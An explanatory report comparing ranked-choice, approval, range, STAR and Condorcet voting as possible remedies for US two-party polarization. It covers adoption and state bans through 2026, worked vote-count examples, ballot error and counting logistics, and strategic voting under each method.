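# Approval, Ranked-Choice and Range Voting as Remedies for Two-Party Polarization in the United States

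## Two-party polarization and the proposals to change the ballot

Most elections in the United States use plurality voting, in which each voter marks one candidate and the candidate with the most marks wins, even without a majority. Reformers have proposed several other ballots. In ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority of the ballots still being counted. In approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In range voting, voters score each candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Many supporters of these methods argue that plurality voting protects two hostile parties, and that a different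 ballot would weaken those parties or pull them toward the middle.

Polarization has two meanings here. The first, ideological polarization, is the distance on policy between the parties or between voters. Political scientists measure it in Congress by using members' recorded votes to place them on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that the average House Democrat had moved from −0.31 in 1971–72 to −0.38 fifty years later, and the average House Republican from 0.25 to 0.51. The gap grew from 0.56 to 0.89, mostly because Republicans moved right.

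Affective polarization is the dislike and distrust that supporters of one party feel toward those of the other. In another Pew survey from 2022, 62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats held a very unfavorable view of the opposing party, up from 21% and 17% in 1994. A voter with moderate views on taxes and immigration may still detest the other side, so a reform could reduce polarization over policy without reducing affective polarization, or the reverse.

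### Why plurality voting favors two parties

Nearly all American legislators represent single-seat districts, where the runner-up gets no seat. This creates the problem of spoilers, losing candidates whose presence changes which of the others wins. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, with 2,912,790 to Al Gore's 2,912,253. Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488. If Nader's supporters had all voted in a two-way race and split 60 to 40 for Gore, Gore would have gained about 19,500 votes on Bush. A voter who liked Nader best and Gore second had good reason to vote for Gore.

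Maurice Duverger, a French political scientist, argued in the early 1950s that plurality voting in single-seat districts tends to produce a two-party system, a pattern now known as Duverger's law. He gave two reasons. First, small parties win few seats for their votes, because a party with 15% support everywhere can finish third in every district and win no seats. Second, voters notice this and desert the small party for whichever large one they dislike less. In Britain's 2024 general election, Reform UK took about 14% of the vote but only 5 of 650 seats. The same election also shows the law's limits, since more than 40% of voters chose a party other than the two largest.

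Two-party competition does not necessarily produce polarization. Suppose voters are arranged on a line from left to right and each votes for the nearer of two candidates. The winner is the candidate closer to the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. That candidate gets the votes of the median voter and everyone on the side away from the opponent, which is a majority. Both parties should therefore move toward the middle, but in Congress they have moved apart.

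Reformers usually blame the party primary for polarization. In a safe seat, one party's nominee is almost sure to win in November, so the few people who vote in that party's primary in effect choose the winner months earlier. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) puts turnout in most legislative primaries at around 20% and estimates that 7% of the electorate has chosen 87% of the House of Representatives. In a crowded field, a candidate can win the nomination with a small share of the primary vote. An incumbent in such a seat has more to fear from a more extreme primary challenger than from the other party.

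Few people choose the nominees, but those figures don't measure how extreme these voters are. In 2014, Eric McGhee and colleagues compared state legislators nominated in closed and open primaries and concluded that opening a primary to more voters had little if any effect on how extreme the winners were. Even so, the diagnosis has shaped what reformers propose. Several recent state measures combined ranked-choice voting with a top-four primary, which is open to all candidates and voters and advances the four candidates with the most votes to the general election.

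### Three ways a new ballot might help

One hope for these proposals is that they will elect more moderate candidates. If winning requires broad acceptance and not just a loyal base, candidates near the median voter should win more often, and the parties in the legislature should move closer together. Backers of approval voting in California make this case in California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026). In the state's June 2026 primary for governor, voters could mark only one of 61 candidates, and the two who advanced received 28% and 24.6% of the vote. With so many candidates, nobody can tell from the results whether most voters reject a candidate or whether the candidate's natural supporters were split among several similar ones.

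A new ballot might also produce more parties. If voters could support a small party without helping the candidate they like least, they would have less reason to desert it, and politics might stop being a contest between two camps. This would address only the half of Duverger's law that concerns voters' behavior. A third party would still have to finish first in a district to win a seat, which is why some reformers want proportional representation, with several members per district and seats roughly in proportion to votes. Having more parties could also give more radical factions a platform of their own.

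Ranked-choice voting may also affect the tone of campaigns, because a candidate who wants to be the second choice of a rival's supporters has a reason not to insult them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections*, reports that several candidates in that November's local races praised and endorsed one another. Hutchinson writes for FairVote, which campaigns for the method, and covers places including Portland, Boulder and the San Francisco Bay Area. Courtesy among candidates in heavily Democratic cities is weak evidence about hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Gaines and Gimpel (2025), in *Partisan Division on Ranked-Choice Voting*, describe the research on campaign civility as mixed. Brookings, however, credits ranked-choice voting with more civil campaigns and more moderate winners, though it relies on a handful of contests, chiefly in Alaska,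 New York City and San Francisco.

A method can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. A rule that always elected the candidate nearest the median voter might fill a legislature with only moderate Democrats and moderate Republicans. A rule that brought in five parties might seat members further from the center than any current member. Another might lead candidates to speak kindly of each other without changing who wins.

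Some doubt that the voting rule explains polarization. Americans used plurality voting throughout the twentieth century, including the decades when many Republicans in Congress voted to the left of many Democrats, so the rule alone cannot explain why the parties separated. Other explanations include the departure of conservative Southerners from the Democratic Party after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, partisan cable news, and the growing weight of national issues in local races. Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on the voting rule as the explanation. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tracked affective polarization in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. It fell in Britain, which elects its parliament by plurality voting, and rose in Switzerland and Denmark, which use proportional representation, though it rose most in the United States. Plurality voting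 may still make polarization harder to reduce, but reformers often claim more than that.

Others regard the pressure toward two parties as a merit. Any group that wants to govern needs something close to a majority. Under plurality voting, it mostly builds that support before the election by forming a broad coalition behind one candidate, so voters can see the bargain and vote against it. With many parties, leaders strike the bargain after the election. On this view, it is reasonable to give power to the largest group that can agree on a candidate, even if that group is less than half the voters. One objection is that a candidate can win with 40% of the vote when the other 60% would have preferred almost anyone else. Another is that a broad coalition offers little choice to voters in safe seats.

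### Who supports which method

The nonprofit FairVote leads the national campaign for ranked-choice voting. Its main argument is that a vote for a weak candidate need not be wasted. Hutchinson estimates that in the November 2026 local races, at least 70,000 voters ranked a lower-placed candidate first and still had their ballots count for a backup with a chance of winning. FairVote's chief executive, Meredith Sumpter, adds that candidates need majority support to win. This means a majority of the ballots still counting in the last round, which can be fewer than all the ballots cast. FairVote also promotes a proportional version of the method for electing several members of a body at once.

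The main group promoting approval voting was the Center for Election Science, founded in 2011, which helped local activists win adoption in Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri. The center valued the method for finding broadly acceptable winners. The ballot is also appealingly simple, since the instruction changes from "vote for one" to "vote for as many as you approve of" and counties still add up marks as they do today. In September 2026 the center's board voted to dissolve it. Its programs pass to the Utah Approves Education Fund and the Equal Vote Coalition, according to Independent Political Report's *Approval Voting Group Center for Election Science to End Operations* (2026).

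The Equal Vote Coalition is best known for promoting STAR voting, a form of range voting in which the winner is whichever of the two highest-scoring candidates is scored higher on more ballots. Advocates of plain range voting, including the mathematician Warren Smith, value scores because, unlike rankings, they record how strongly a voter likes each candidate. Others favor Condorcet methods, which always elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-person race, if there is one. Ranked-choice voting sometimes does not elect that candidate. The economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen have argued for Condorcet methods, but no campaign of FairVote's size promotes them.

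Effective altruists, who try to use money and effort where they do the most good, paid for much of the approval voting campaign. EA Forum's *Center for Election Science* lists more than $2.4 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, and $300,000 from the Future Fund, as of August 2022. Some in the movement objected that marking a second candidate can make a voter's favorite lose, that shrewd campaigns would exploit this, and that approval voting had almost no record in competitive elections. They preferred ranked-choice voting, largely because it had such a record and was more likely to be adopted. Defenders of approval voting answered that every voting method breaks some desirable rule, so a single failure is not enough to reject one. They relied on simulations in which approval voting usually satisfied voters better than ranked-choice voting did, and both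 did much better than plurality voting.

Much of the disagreement was about what happens after a first reform. If any replacement is a large improvement over plurality voting, it makes sense to back whichever one can pass in a given place. But governments seldom change their voting rules twice, so a second-best method might last for generations. A disappointing one might also discourage other places from reform.

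### Adoptions, defeats and bans at the end of 2026

Ranked-choice voting is the only one of these methods used in many parts of the country. Alaska, Maine and Hawaii use it for at least some statewide elections, and cities in 14 states, which may include those three, use it locally, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). *A big night for ranked choice voting* (Sumpter, 2026) reports that 10 cities used it in 2016 and projects a current total of more than 50 cities, counties and states, with over 17 million residents.

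*Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?* (Bailey, 2026) lists six states whose voters rejected statewide proposals to change their elections in 2024: Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota. South Dakota's proposal was a top-two primary without ranking. Montana voters rejected a top-four primary by only 51% to 49%, and a companion measure on majority winners by 60% to 40%. Colorado's combination of a top-four primary and ranked-choice voting lost by 53.5% to 46.5%, and Idaho's by 70% to 30%. Nevada voters had approved a similar plan in 2022, but the state constitution required a second vote, and in 2024 they rejected it by 53% to 47%.

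These measures failed despite the money behind them. Supporters in Colorado raised $15 million and began with a 64% to 25% lead in their own poll, but opponents then made the out-of-state donors an issue. In an exit poll that Brookings cites, 46% of Colorado's "no" voters gave confusion as an important reason, and 38% cited the loss of "one person, one vote." Bailey, who supports reform, thinks all the defeats were avoidable and blames campaigns for going to the ballot before building local support.

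City voters have been more receptive to ranked-choice voting. Washington, D.C., adopted it in 2024. Longmont, Colorado, followed in November 2026 with 56% in favor, for use from 2029. An advocate's tally in Buskey (2026), *Longmont, CO votes to adopt ranked choice voting*, shows 35 wins in the last 37 city ballot measures. Honolulu voters rejected it on the same day as Longmont's vote, as Winger (2026) reported in *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*, while a measure in Irvine was ahead in the early count. Alaskans also voted, for the second time, against repealing their system.

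Far fewer places use approval voting. St. Louis uses it in city primaries, but North Dakota's legislature ended its use in Fargo in 2025. The California proposal would apply it to non-presidential primaries, with the top two candidates still advancing. Winger (2026) reports in *California Initiative for Approval Voting* that the proposal's backers need 546,651 signatures. No state elects its officials by range voting, STAR voting or a Condorcet method.

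Nineteen states now prohibit ranked-choice voting; none did before 2022. Gaines and Gimpel's count of seventeen was correct when they published it in November 2025, before Indiana and Ohio passed their bans.

| Year | States that banned ranked-choice voting | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Florida, Tennessee | 2 |
| 2023 | Idaho, Montana, South Dakota | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Oklahoma | 11 |
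| 2025 | Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, North Dakota, West Virginia, Wyoming | 17 |
| 2026 | Indiana, Ohio | 19 |

The bans vary in force. Indiana's ban had no immediate effect because no city there used ranked-choice voting. Ohio's constitution lets cities choose their own election rules, so legislators instead chose to withhold a city's share of the state's local government fund if it adopts ranked-choice voting.

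Republicans passed nearly all of these laws. At the time, they controlled both legislative chambers in all nineteen states and the governorship in all but Kansas and Kentucky. Gaines and Gimpel found that in most of the roll calls, Republican legislators voted almost unanimously for a ban and Democrats almost unanimously against it. Across the eight states and five municipalities that held referendums in 2024, opposition to ranked-choice voting rose with Donald Trump's share of the vote. IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, a summary from the University of Illinois institute that published the study, gives the correlation among the states as 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These figures are based on totals for whole places, so they don't show how individual Republicans or Democrats voted.

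Party loyalty does not fully explain the resistance in these data, since opposition was higher than Trump's vote share would predict everywhere except Alaska and Richmond, California. Democratic organizations have also fought ranked-choice voting where it threatened arrangements that suited them. Colorado's Democratic Party opposed the state's 2024 measure, and both major parties opposed Nevada's. *DNC Could Ban Ranked Choice Voting in 2028* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Democratic National Committee was considering a rule that would award presidential delegates as though voters had ranked only their first choice. Rob Sand, the Democrat elected governor of Iowa in November, opposes ranked-choice voting and favors approval voting, according to *Iowa Governor-Elect Rob Sand Criticizes Top-Two Systems, and Favors Approval Voting* (Winger, 2026). Trump has called ranked-choice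 voting a Democratic scam, but Gaines and Gimpel consider the belief that it favors Democrats largely untested.

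## How each method picks a winner from the same voters

Two voting methods can give the same seat to different candidates even when every voter's opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 voters are choosing among three candidates, Left, Center and Right, and have these preferences:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Left | Center | Right |
| 16 | Center | Left | Right |
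| 8 | Center | Right | Left |
| 40 | Right | Center | Left |

In this example, the partisans are the 76 voters who rank Left or Right first, and all of them rank Center second. Everyone votes honestly, but strategic voters would fill in some ballots differently, which could change several results.

### Plurality and ranked-choice voting

Under plurality voting, Right gets 40 votes, Left 36 and Center 24, so Right wins, although 52 of the 100 voters like Right least.

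Ranked-choice voting starts with the same first choices. No candidate has more than 50, so officials eliminate Center, who has the fewest, and transfer each of Center's 24 ballots to that voter's next choice. Left gains 16 votes and Right gains 8, so Left wins 52 to 48.

Switching to ranked-choice voting changes the winner from one partisan to the other. Center gets no benefit from being the second choice of all 76 partisans, because officials look at a ballot's second choice only after eliminating its first. Left and Right both reach the final round, so their supporters' lower rankings don't affect the result.

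Some voters don't rank every candidate. Their ballots are called truncated, and a truncated ballot that ranks only one candidate is a bullet vote. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* reports that 71% of voters rank more than one candidate. Once officials eliminate every candidate ranked on a truncated ballot, the ballot is exhausted and drops out of the count. If five of the 16 voters who rank Left second had ranked only Center, Right would beat Left 48 to 47, winning a majority of the 95 ballots still in the count but not of the 100 cast.

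With three candidates, ranked-choice voting gives the same result as a separate runoff between the top two, provided the same people vote and keep the same preferences. With four or more, the results can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 19 voters in which A has 7 first choices, B has 5, D has 4 and C has 3. In a runoff between the top two, A beats B 10 to 9. Under ranked-choice voting, officials first eliminate C, and C's three ballots go to D, which puts D ahead of B. They then eliminate B, and D beats A 12 to 7.

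### The Condorcet winner and the center squeeze

Condorcet methods compare the candidates two at a time. Center beats Left 64 to 36 because Right's 40 supporters prefer Center to Left. Center also beats Right 60 to 40 because Left's 36 supporters prefer it to Right. Center is therefore the Condorcet winner, and any Condorcet method would elect it.

Right would lose a two-person race against either of the other candidates, which makes Right the Condorcet loser, yet plurality voting elects Right. McCune and Wilson (2026) explain in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* that, barring ties, ranked-choice voting never elects a Condorcet loser, because such a candidate would lose the final round to any opponent. In this electorate, ranked-choice voting doesn't elect Right, but it also fails to elect the candidate who would win every two-person race.

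Center does well in these comparisons because Center stands between Left and Right. If the voters line up from left to right, Left's 36 supporters come first, then Center's 24, then Right's 40, so the median voter supports Center. The economist Duncan Black proved that a Condorcet method elects the median voter's favorite when candidates can be ordered along a line like this and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, trace the modern case for Condorcet methods as a remedy for polarization partly to this result.

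Center lost under ranked-choice voting through a center squeeze, in which rivals on both sides take so many first choices that officials eliminate a centrist Condorcet winner early. This also happened in Alaska's 2022 special election for the U.S. House. McCune and Wilson show that, with three candidates, a Condorcet winner loses under ranked-choice voting only when that candidate has the fewest first choices. *The Australian Vote* (2025) proves a related result for any number of candidates, that a Condorcet winner who holds more than a third of all the votes at any stage of the count is certain to win. This is because a candidate with more than a third of the votes cannot be last when three remain, and a Condorcet winner who reaches the final round wins it.

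Center would have won if seven of Left's 36 supporters had liked Center slightly better than Left and therefore ranked Center first and Left second. The first choices would then have been 29 for Left, 31 for Center and 40 for Right. Officials would have eliminated Left, and Center would have beaten Right by 60 to 40, despite being the first choice of less than a third of voters.

Some elections have no Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson analyze a 2021 Minneapolis city council race in which the ballots show that Yusra Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon head-to-head and Gordon would have beaten Robin Worlobah, but Worlobah beat Arab in the final round by 4,056 votes to 4,037. Condorcet methods need another rule to settle such cycles. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. The choice of rule seldom matters, since more than 99% of the simulated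 and real elections in the study had a Condorcet winner.

Whether Center should win is debatable. Majorities of 60 and 64 voters prefer Center to the other candidates, and electing anyone else overrides one of those majorities. But only 24 voters ranked Center first, and McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate a winner with the fewest first choices. Rankings also don't show how much the partisans like Center. They may think Center is almost as good as their favorite, or almost as bad as the other side. Voters can record that difference on an approval or range ballot.

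### Approval voting

The rankings in the example do not determine who wins under approval voting, because a voter who prefers Left to Center and Center to Right could honestly approve either Left alone or both Left and Center.

Suppose Center's own supporters approve nobody else. Left then has 36 approvals, Right has 40, and Center has 24 plus however many partisans also approve Center. Center wins with 41 if 17 of the 76 partisans approve it, ties with Right if 16 do, and loses to Right if fewer do.

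If all of Center's supporters also approve their second choice, Left rises to 52 approvals and Right to 48. Center then needs approval from 29 partisans to win, and Left wins if fewer than 28 approve Center. Any of the three candidates can therefore win without any voter changing the order of their preferences.

FairVote objects that people understand "approve" differently. Some voters mark only candidates they like, while others mark everyone they could tolerate, so two people with identical opinions may cast different ballots. The ballots alone cannot show whether the 17 partisans who approve Center find Center more acceptable than the other 59 do or just use the word more loosely. If they find Center more acceptable, approval voting records a difference in opinion that rankings miss, but if they use the word more loosely, the winner depends on how voters interpret "approve".

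### Range voting and STAR voting

For range voting, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, every voter gives 10 to their favorite and 0 to their last choice, and Center's supporters give their second choice 4. Left gets 360 points from Left's supporters and 64 from Center's, for a total of 424. Right gets 400 from Right's supporters and 32 from Center's, for a total of 432. Center gets 240 points from Center's supporters, plus whatever points the 76 supporters of Left and Right give.

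STAR voting uses the same kind of ballot but adds a runoff between the two candidates with the highest totals. Under STAR Voting Action's *STAR Voting Technical Specifications* (2024), each ballot counts in the runoff as one full vote for the finalist the voter scored higher, however small the difference. A ballot that scores both finalists equally counts as no preference. Real STAR ballots use scores from 0 to 5, but halving every score in the example would not change the results.

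| Partisans' average score for Center | Left | Center | Right | Range winner | STAR finalists | STAR winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 424 | 620 | 432 | Center | Center and Right | Center, 60 to 40 |
| 2.5 | 424 | 430 | 432 | Right | Right and Center | Center, 60 to 40 |
| 2 | 424 | 392 | 432 | Right | Right and Left | Left, 52 to 48 |

When partisans give Center 5, Center wins easily under both range and STAR voting. When they give Center 2, Center has the lowest total. Range voting then elects Right, the Condorcet loser, while STAR voting elects Left after Center misses the runoff. The STAR result is much like the center squeeze under ranked-choice voting, except that Center misses the runoff because of low scores rather than too few first choices. In the middle row, half the partisans give Center 2 and half give 3. Right wins under range voting by two points, but Center reaches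 and wins the STAR runoff.

The voters' rankings are the same in all three rows, so ranked-choice voting would elect Left every time. Its result depends mainly on how many voters rank each candidate first. The result under approval voting depends on whether voters also approve their second choice, and under range voting on how highly they score that candidate. A centrist whom everyone ranks second can win easily or finish last under either of these two methods.

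A majority's favorite can lose under range voting because scores record strength of feeling. Suppose 60 voters give A 10 and B 8, while 40 give B 10 and A 0. B wins by 880 points to 600, although 60 voters prefer A. The same can happen under approval voting if A's supporters approve both candidates and B's approve only B. FairVote considers this a serious defect. Advocates of range voting can reply that B is the better choice, since A's supporters lose little if B wins and B's supporters would lose a great deal if A won. That reply assumes that one voter's 8 means about the same as another's, which nobody can check. In a STAR runoff, A would win by 60 to 40.

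### What voters have to do

The hardest part of filling in an approval ballot is deciding which candidates are acceptable. The Center for Civic Design's *What we've learned about designing for new voting methods* describes ballot tests in which participants expected to mark only as many candidates as there were seats. Ranking was easier to explain to them than approval. Some felt that voting for just one candidate was more legitimate and made them think harder about the choice.

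Ranking gives voters more ways to make a mistake, and local rules determine how officials handle those mistakes. Under the Maine Secretary of State's *Rules Governing the Administration of Elections Determined by Ranked-Choice Voting*, officials ignore a single skipped ranking and move to the next one. Two skipped rankings in a row exhaust the ballot. If a voter gives two candidates the same rank, that ranking and every later one are void. STAR voting allows equal scores and counts a blank as zero, so fewer kinds of marks are invalid.

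Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, tested how much these differences matter. Shortly before the March 2020 primaries, they gave more than 6,000 people online a mock presidential ballot with six or eight candidates. They randomly assigned each person to mark one candidate, rank the candidates or grade them. People who ranked or graded were more likely to break at least one instruction than people who marked one candidate. With eight candidates, mistakes were about 11 percentage points more likely on ranked ballots than on single-mark ballots, though the software offered only six rankings, which probably caused some of those errors. Ranking and grading did not lead to more ballots that officials could not have counted at all. A mistake on one of those ballots usually left a usable vote elsewhere on it, whereas marking two candidates on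 a single-mark ballot always spoils it.

The experiment did not include approval ballots, and an online test cannot reproduce a polling place. Two newer studies, one on New York City, concluded that ranked-choice voting does increase error rates. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in recent research on ranked choice voting ballot error rates* disputes both studies' methods and argues that officials reject very few ranked ballots.

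### What election staff have to do

For plurality, approval and range voting, staff at each polling place can add up their own ballots and report one total per candidate. In STAR voting, the finalists aren't known until every score is in, so staff also record, for each pair of candidates, how many voters scored one above the other. A Condorcet count uses only these pair counts, not the scores. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, which is manageable, and each polling place can still finish its own part of the count.

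Local staff can't finish a ranked-choice count on their own, because they don't know whom to eliminate until they have the totals from everywhere. They could report how many voters chose each possible ranking, but ten candidates can be fully ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so officials collect all the ballot records in one place. In Maine, towns count first choices as in any election and send the results to the state within three business days. If no candidate has more than half, the secretary of state's office supervises the later rounds. The Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center estimates that the software needs only seconds or minutes once it has the records, so most of the time goes to collecting them.

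Switching to ranked ballots may also require a new ballot layout, more paper and new equipment, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Alternative Voting Methods in the United States*. Federal certification offers limited help, since the commission's *Explanation on Federal Certification of Voting Systems Utilizing Ranked Choice Voting* (2023) sets no specific requirements for ranked-choice equipment. The rules vary so much from place to place that manufacturers must instead document how their systems support the method.

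Many states automatically order a recount when the leading candidates are close, but the commission notes that these laws often leave unclear whether staff should recount every round or only the last. An earlier round can also decide the winner. In the Minneapolis race, Gordon was eliminated with 2,800 votes to Worlobah's 2,879. If Worlobah had finished last in that round, Arab would have faced Gordon in the final round and won the seat.

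## Honest and strategic voting under each method

An honest ballot follows the voter's real order of preference. A strategic ballot is the one the voter expects to produce the best result, given how others will probably vote. Under plurality voting, the two differ when a voter's favorite has little chance of winning. In the 100-voter example, Right beats Left 40 to 36 when everyone votes honestly. If five of the 16 Center supporters who prefer Left to Right vote for Left instead, Left wins 41 to 40, and those five get their second choice rather than their last.

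Reformers hope to free voters from choosing between honest and strategic voting, but no reasonable method can do so in every election. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if chance plays no part in the count, a method gives every voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do only if one person's ballot settles the result or only two results are possible. So with three or more candidates, some voters will sometimes do better by considering how others will vote. Gibbard's proof does not show how often this happens or how much those voters gain. They do not necessarily have to misstate their order of preference, since under approval voting they may only have to decide how many candidates to mark.

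### Two competing guarantees

Advocates of ranked-choice and approval voting argue mostly about two guarantees. The first, the favorite betrayal criterion, is that a voter never needs to rank or score another candidate above a favorite to get a better result. Approval and range voting meet this criterion because full support for a favorite adds to that candidate's total without lowering anyone else's. Ranked-choice voting fails it because a voter can rank only one candidate first, and first choices determine which candidates officials eliminate.

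A voting method meets the later-no-harm criterion if supporting a second candidate can never hurt a voter's favorite. Ranked-choice voting meets it because a voter's second choice counts only after the favorite is eliminated. Approval and range voting fail it because support for a second candidate counts immediately and can help that candidate beat the favorite.

| Method | Voters never need to put another candidate above a favorite | Supporting a second candidate never hurts the favorite |
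|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice | No | Yes |
| Approval | Yes | No |
| Range | Yes | No |
| STAR | No | No |
| Condorcet | No | No |

Under STAR voting, the points a voter gives a second candidate can keep the voter's favorite out of the runoff. The favorite can also take a runoff place from a compromise candidate who would have won, and then lose.

Condorcet methods lack both guarantees too, but they leave less room for strategy when there is a Condorcet winner. Voters who prefer another candidate to the Condorcet winner have already ranked that candidate higher, so they can't improve the result of that pairing. They can only try burying, which means ranking the Condorcet winner lower in the hope that someone else beats the Condorcet winner. If all 36 Left supporters in the example rank Center last, Right beats Center 76 to 24. Center still beats Left, and Left still beats Right, so there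 is no longer a Condorcet winner. Minimax then elects Right, the candidate those 36 voters like least.

### When ranking a favorite first backfires

Under honest ranked-choice voting, Left wins the example 52 to 48 after officials eliminate Center. If nine of Right's 40 supporters instead rank Center first and Right second, the first choices become 36 for Left, 33 for Center and 31 for Right. Officials then eliminate Right, the 31 ballots go to Center, and Center beats Left 64 to 36. The nine voters get their true second choice, Center, instead of their last choice, Left. If only eight had switched, Center and Right would have tied for last place.

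To use this tactic safely, Right's supporters must predict both the order of elimination and the result of the final round. Suppose 13 of Center's 24 supporters prefer Right to Left, not eight as in the original example. Right would then win an honest election 53 to 47, and the nine voters who ranked Center first would have prevented that victory. Misjudging the second choices of five voters in 100 is enough to make the tactic harm the voters who use it.

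In realistic electorates, voters can gain by voting strategically under ranked-choice voting, but usually less than under plurality voting. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki used the preferences of about 220,000 people in 160 election surveys to calculate how much each person could gain by voting strategically under each method. The Journal of Politics blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* reports that the average gain was about five times as large under plurality when voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically. The gap grew when voters were less certain or strategic voting was more common. However, when voters had precise information and everyone else voted honestly, more voters could gain from strategy under ranked-choice voting than under plurality.

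Campaigns also seem to have little use for elaborate tactics. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examines how many extra votes losing candidates in New York City and Alaska would have needed to win. In 43 of 54 New York elections, adding votes for the candidate alone always required the fewest extra votes within the range tested. In one exception, a city council district, a candidate needed extra votes equal to 27.0% of the total if all of them went to that candidate, but only 20.3% if a small part went to a rival. These figures concern added ballots, so they don't measure what existing voters could gain by changing theirs.

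Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, found that the proportional form of ranked-choice voting also fails the favorite betrayal criterion, as did every other method they studied for filling several seats. They nevertheless judged proportional ranked-choice voting relatively resistant to strategy.

### How many candidates to approve

An approval voter can always safely approve their favorite, so the difficulty is deciding which other candidates to approve. A good approximate rule is to approve every candidate whom the voter values above the expected value of the election, which is the average of the voter's values for all the candidates, weighted by each one's chance of winning.

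Suppose a Left supporter values Left at 10, Center at 6 and Right at 0. If the chances of winning are 0.4 for Left, 0.2 for Center and 0.4 for Right, the expected value of the election is 4 + 1.2 + 0 = 5.2. Center is worth more than that, so the voter should approve both Left and Center. If the chances are instead 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the expected value rises to 7.2, which is more than Center is worth, so the voter should approve only Left.

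The rule works because approving Center matters only if Center is nearly tied for the lead. If the other leader is Right, approving Center may gain the voter 6 points of value. If the other leader is Left, it may lose the voter 4. Suppose each rival's chance of being in that near-tie is proportional to the rival's chance of winning. In the first case, the weighted gain is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the weighted loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. In the second, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 2.4.

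*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule that needs less arithmetic than the expected-value rule. The voter approves everyone they prefer to the leading candidate, and approves the leader only if they prefer that candidate to the main challenger. The two rules sometimes lead to different ballots. If Left is barely ahead of Right, a Left supporter following the simpler rule would approve only Left, while one following the expected-value rule would still approve Center as well.

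Both ballots are honest in the sense that the voter never approves one candidate while leaving out another they like better. With five candidates, most voters have six such ballots, including the blank one and the one that approves everybody. Supporters of approval voting see this as a strength. In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn proved that the method is the most sincere and most strategyproof of the single-ballot methods that don't use rankings, a group that excludes ranked-choice voting.

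Opponents reply that a voter still has to guess who is ahead. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* argues that strategic voters will always have a significant advantage over less informed ones. "Always" is too strong, since many voters would mark the same candidates with or without a poll. But Ogren (2022), in *[Cause Exploration Prizes] Voting Methods*, also considers strategy more salient for approval voters than for voters using most other methods, despite rating approval voting above ranked-choice voting overall.

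### Why strategic range voters use only the top and bottom scores

A range ballot lets the Left supporter in the last example give Center a 6, but a strategic voter would give either 10 or 0. In a large electorate, a single ballot is so small that each point it gives Center helps or hurts the voter by the same amount. If one point helps on balance, the voter should give all 10, and if it hurts, the voter should give none. A strategic range voter therefore gives 10 to the candidates they would approve and 0 to the rest, which turns the range ballot into an approval ballot.

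Voters who use the middle of the scale can lose to voters who give only extreme scores. In the 100-voter example, Center wins with 620 points to Right's 432 when all the partisans score Center at 5. If Right's 40 supporters lower Center to 0, Center drops to 420 and Right wins. Left's 36 supporters, who gave honest scores, get the candidate they like least. They could have prevented this by raising Center to 10, which would have brought Center's total to 600.

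STAR voting discourages this kind of exaggeration. If Right's supporters gave Center 0 in a STAR election, Center would narrowly miss the runoff, and Left would then beat Right 52 to 48. The runoff also gives voters a reason to score their second choice below their favorite, because a ballot that scores both finalists equally counts for neither.

### The Burr dilemma

Approval voting is supposed to let two similar candidates run without splitting their supporters. This works well if those supporters approve both candidates, but each candidate has a reason to want the other's supporters to do so more than their own. *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) named this problem after Aaron Burr, Thomas Jefferson's running mate in 1800.

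Suppose 30 voters prefer A, 25 prefer B and 45 prefer C, and A's and B's supporters all like C least. If those 55 voters approve both A and B, the two tie at 55 and C loses. One of A's supporters can break the tie by withholding approval from B, and one of B's supporters can do the same to A. C still loses if only a few voters do this, but if more than ten on each side do, A and B both fall below 45 and C wins. If all 55 do, C wins with 45 to A's 30 and B's 25, as under plurality voting.

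Game theorists call this kind of standoff Chicken. Each side does best by holding out while the other gives way, but both lose if neither gives way. If B's supporters are sure that A's won't approve B, they should approve A to stop C. A's supporters therefore benefit from appearing stubborn, and B's do too for the same reason. Ranked-choice voting avoids the standoff in this race because voters lose nothing by ranking the other ally second. Officials eliminate B, B's ballots go to A, and A beats C 55 to 45.

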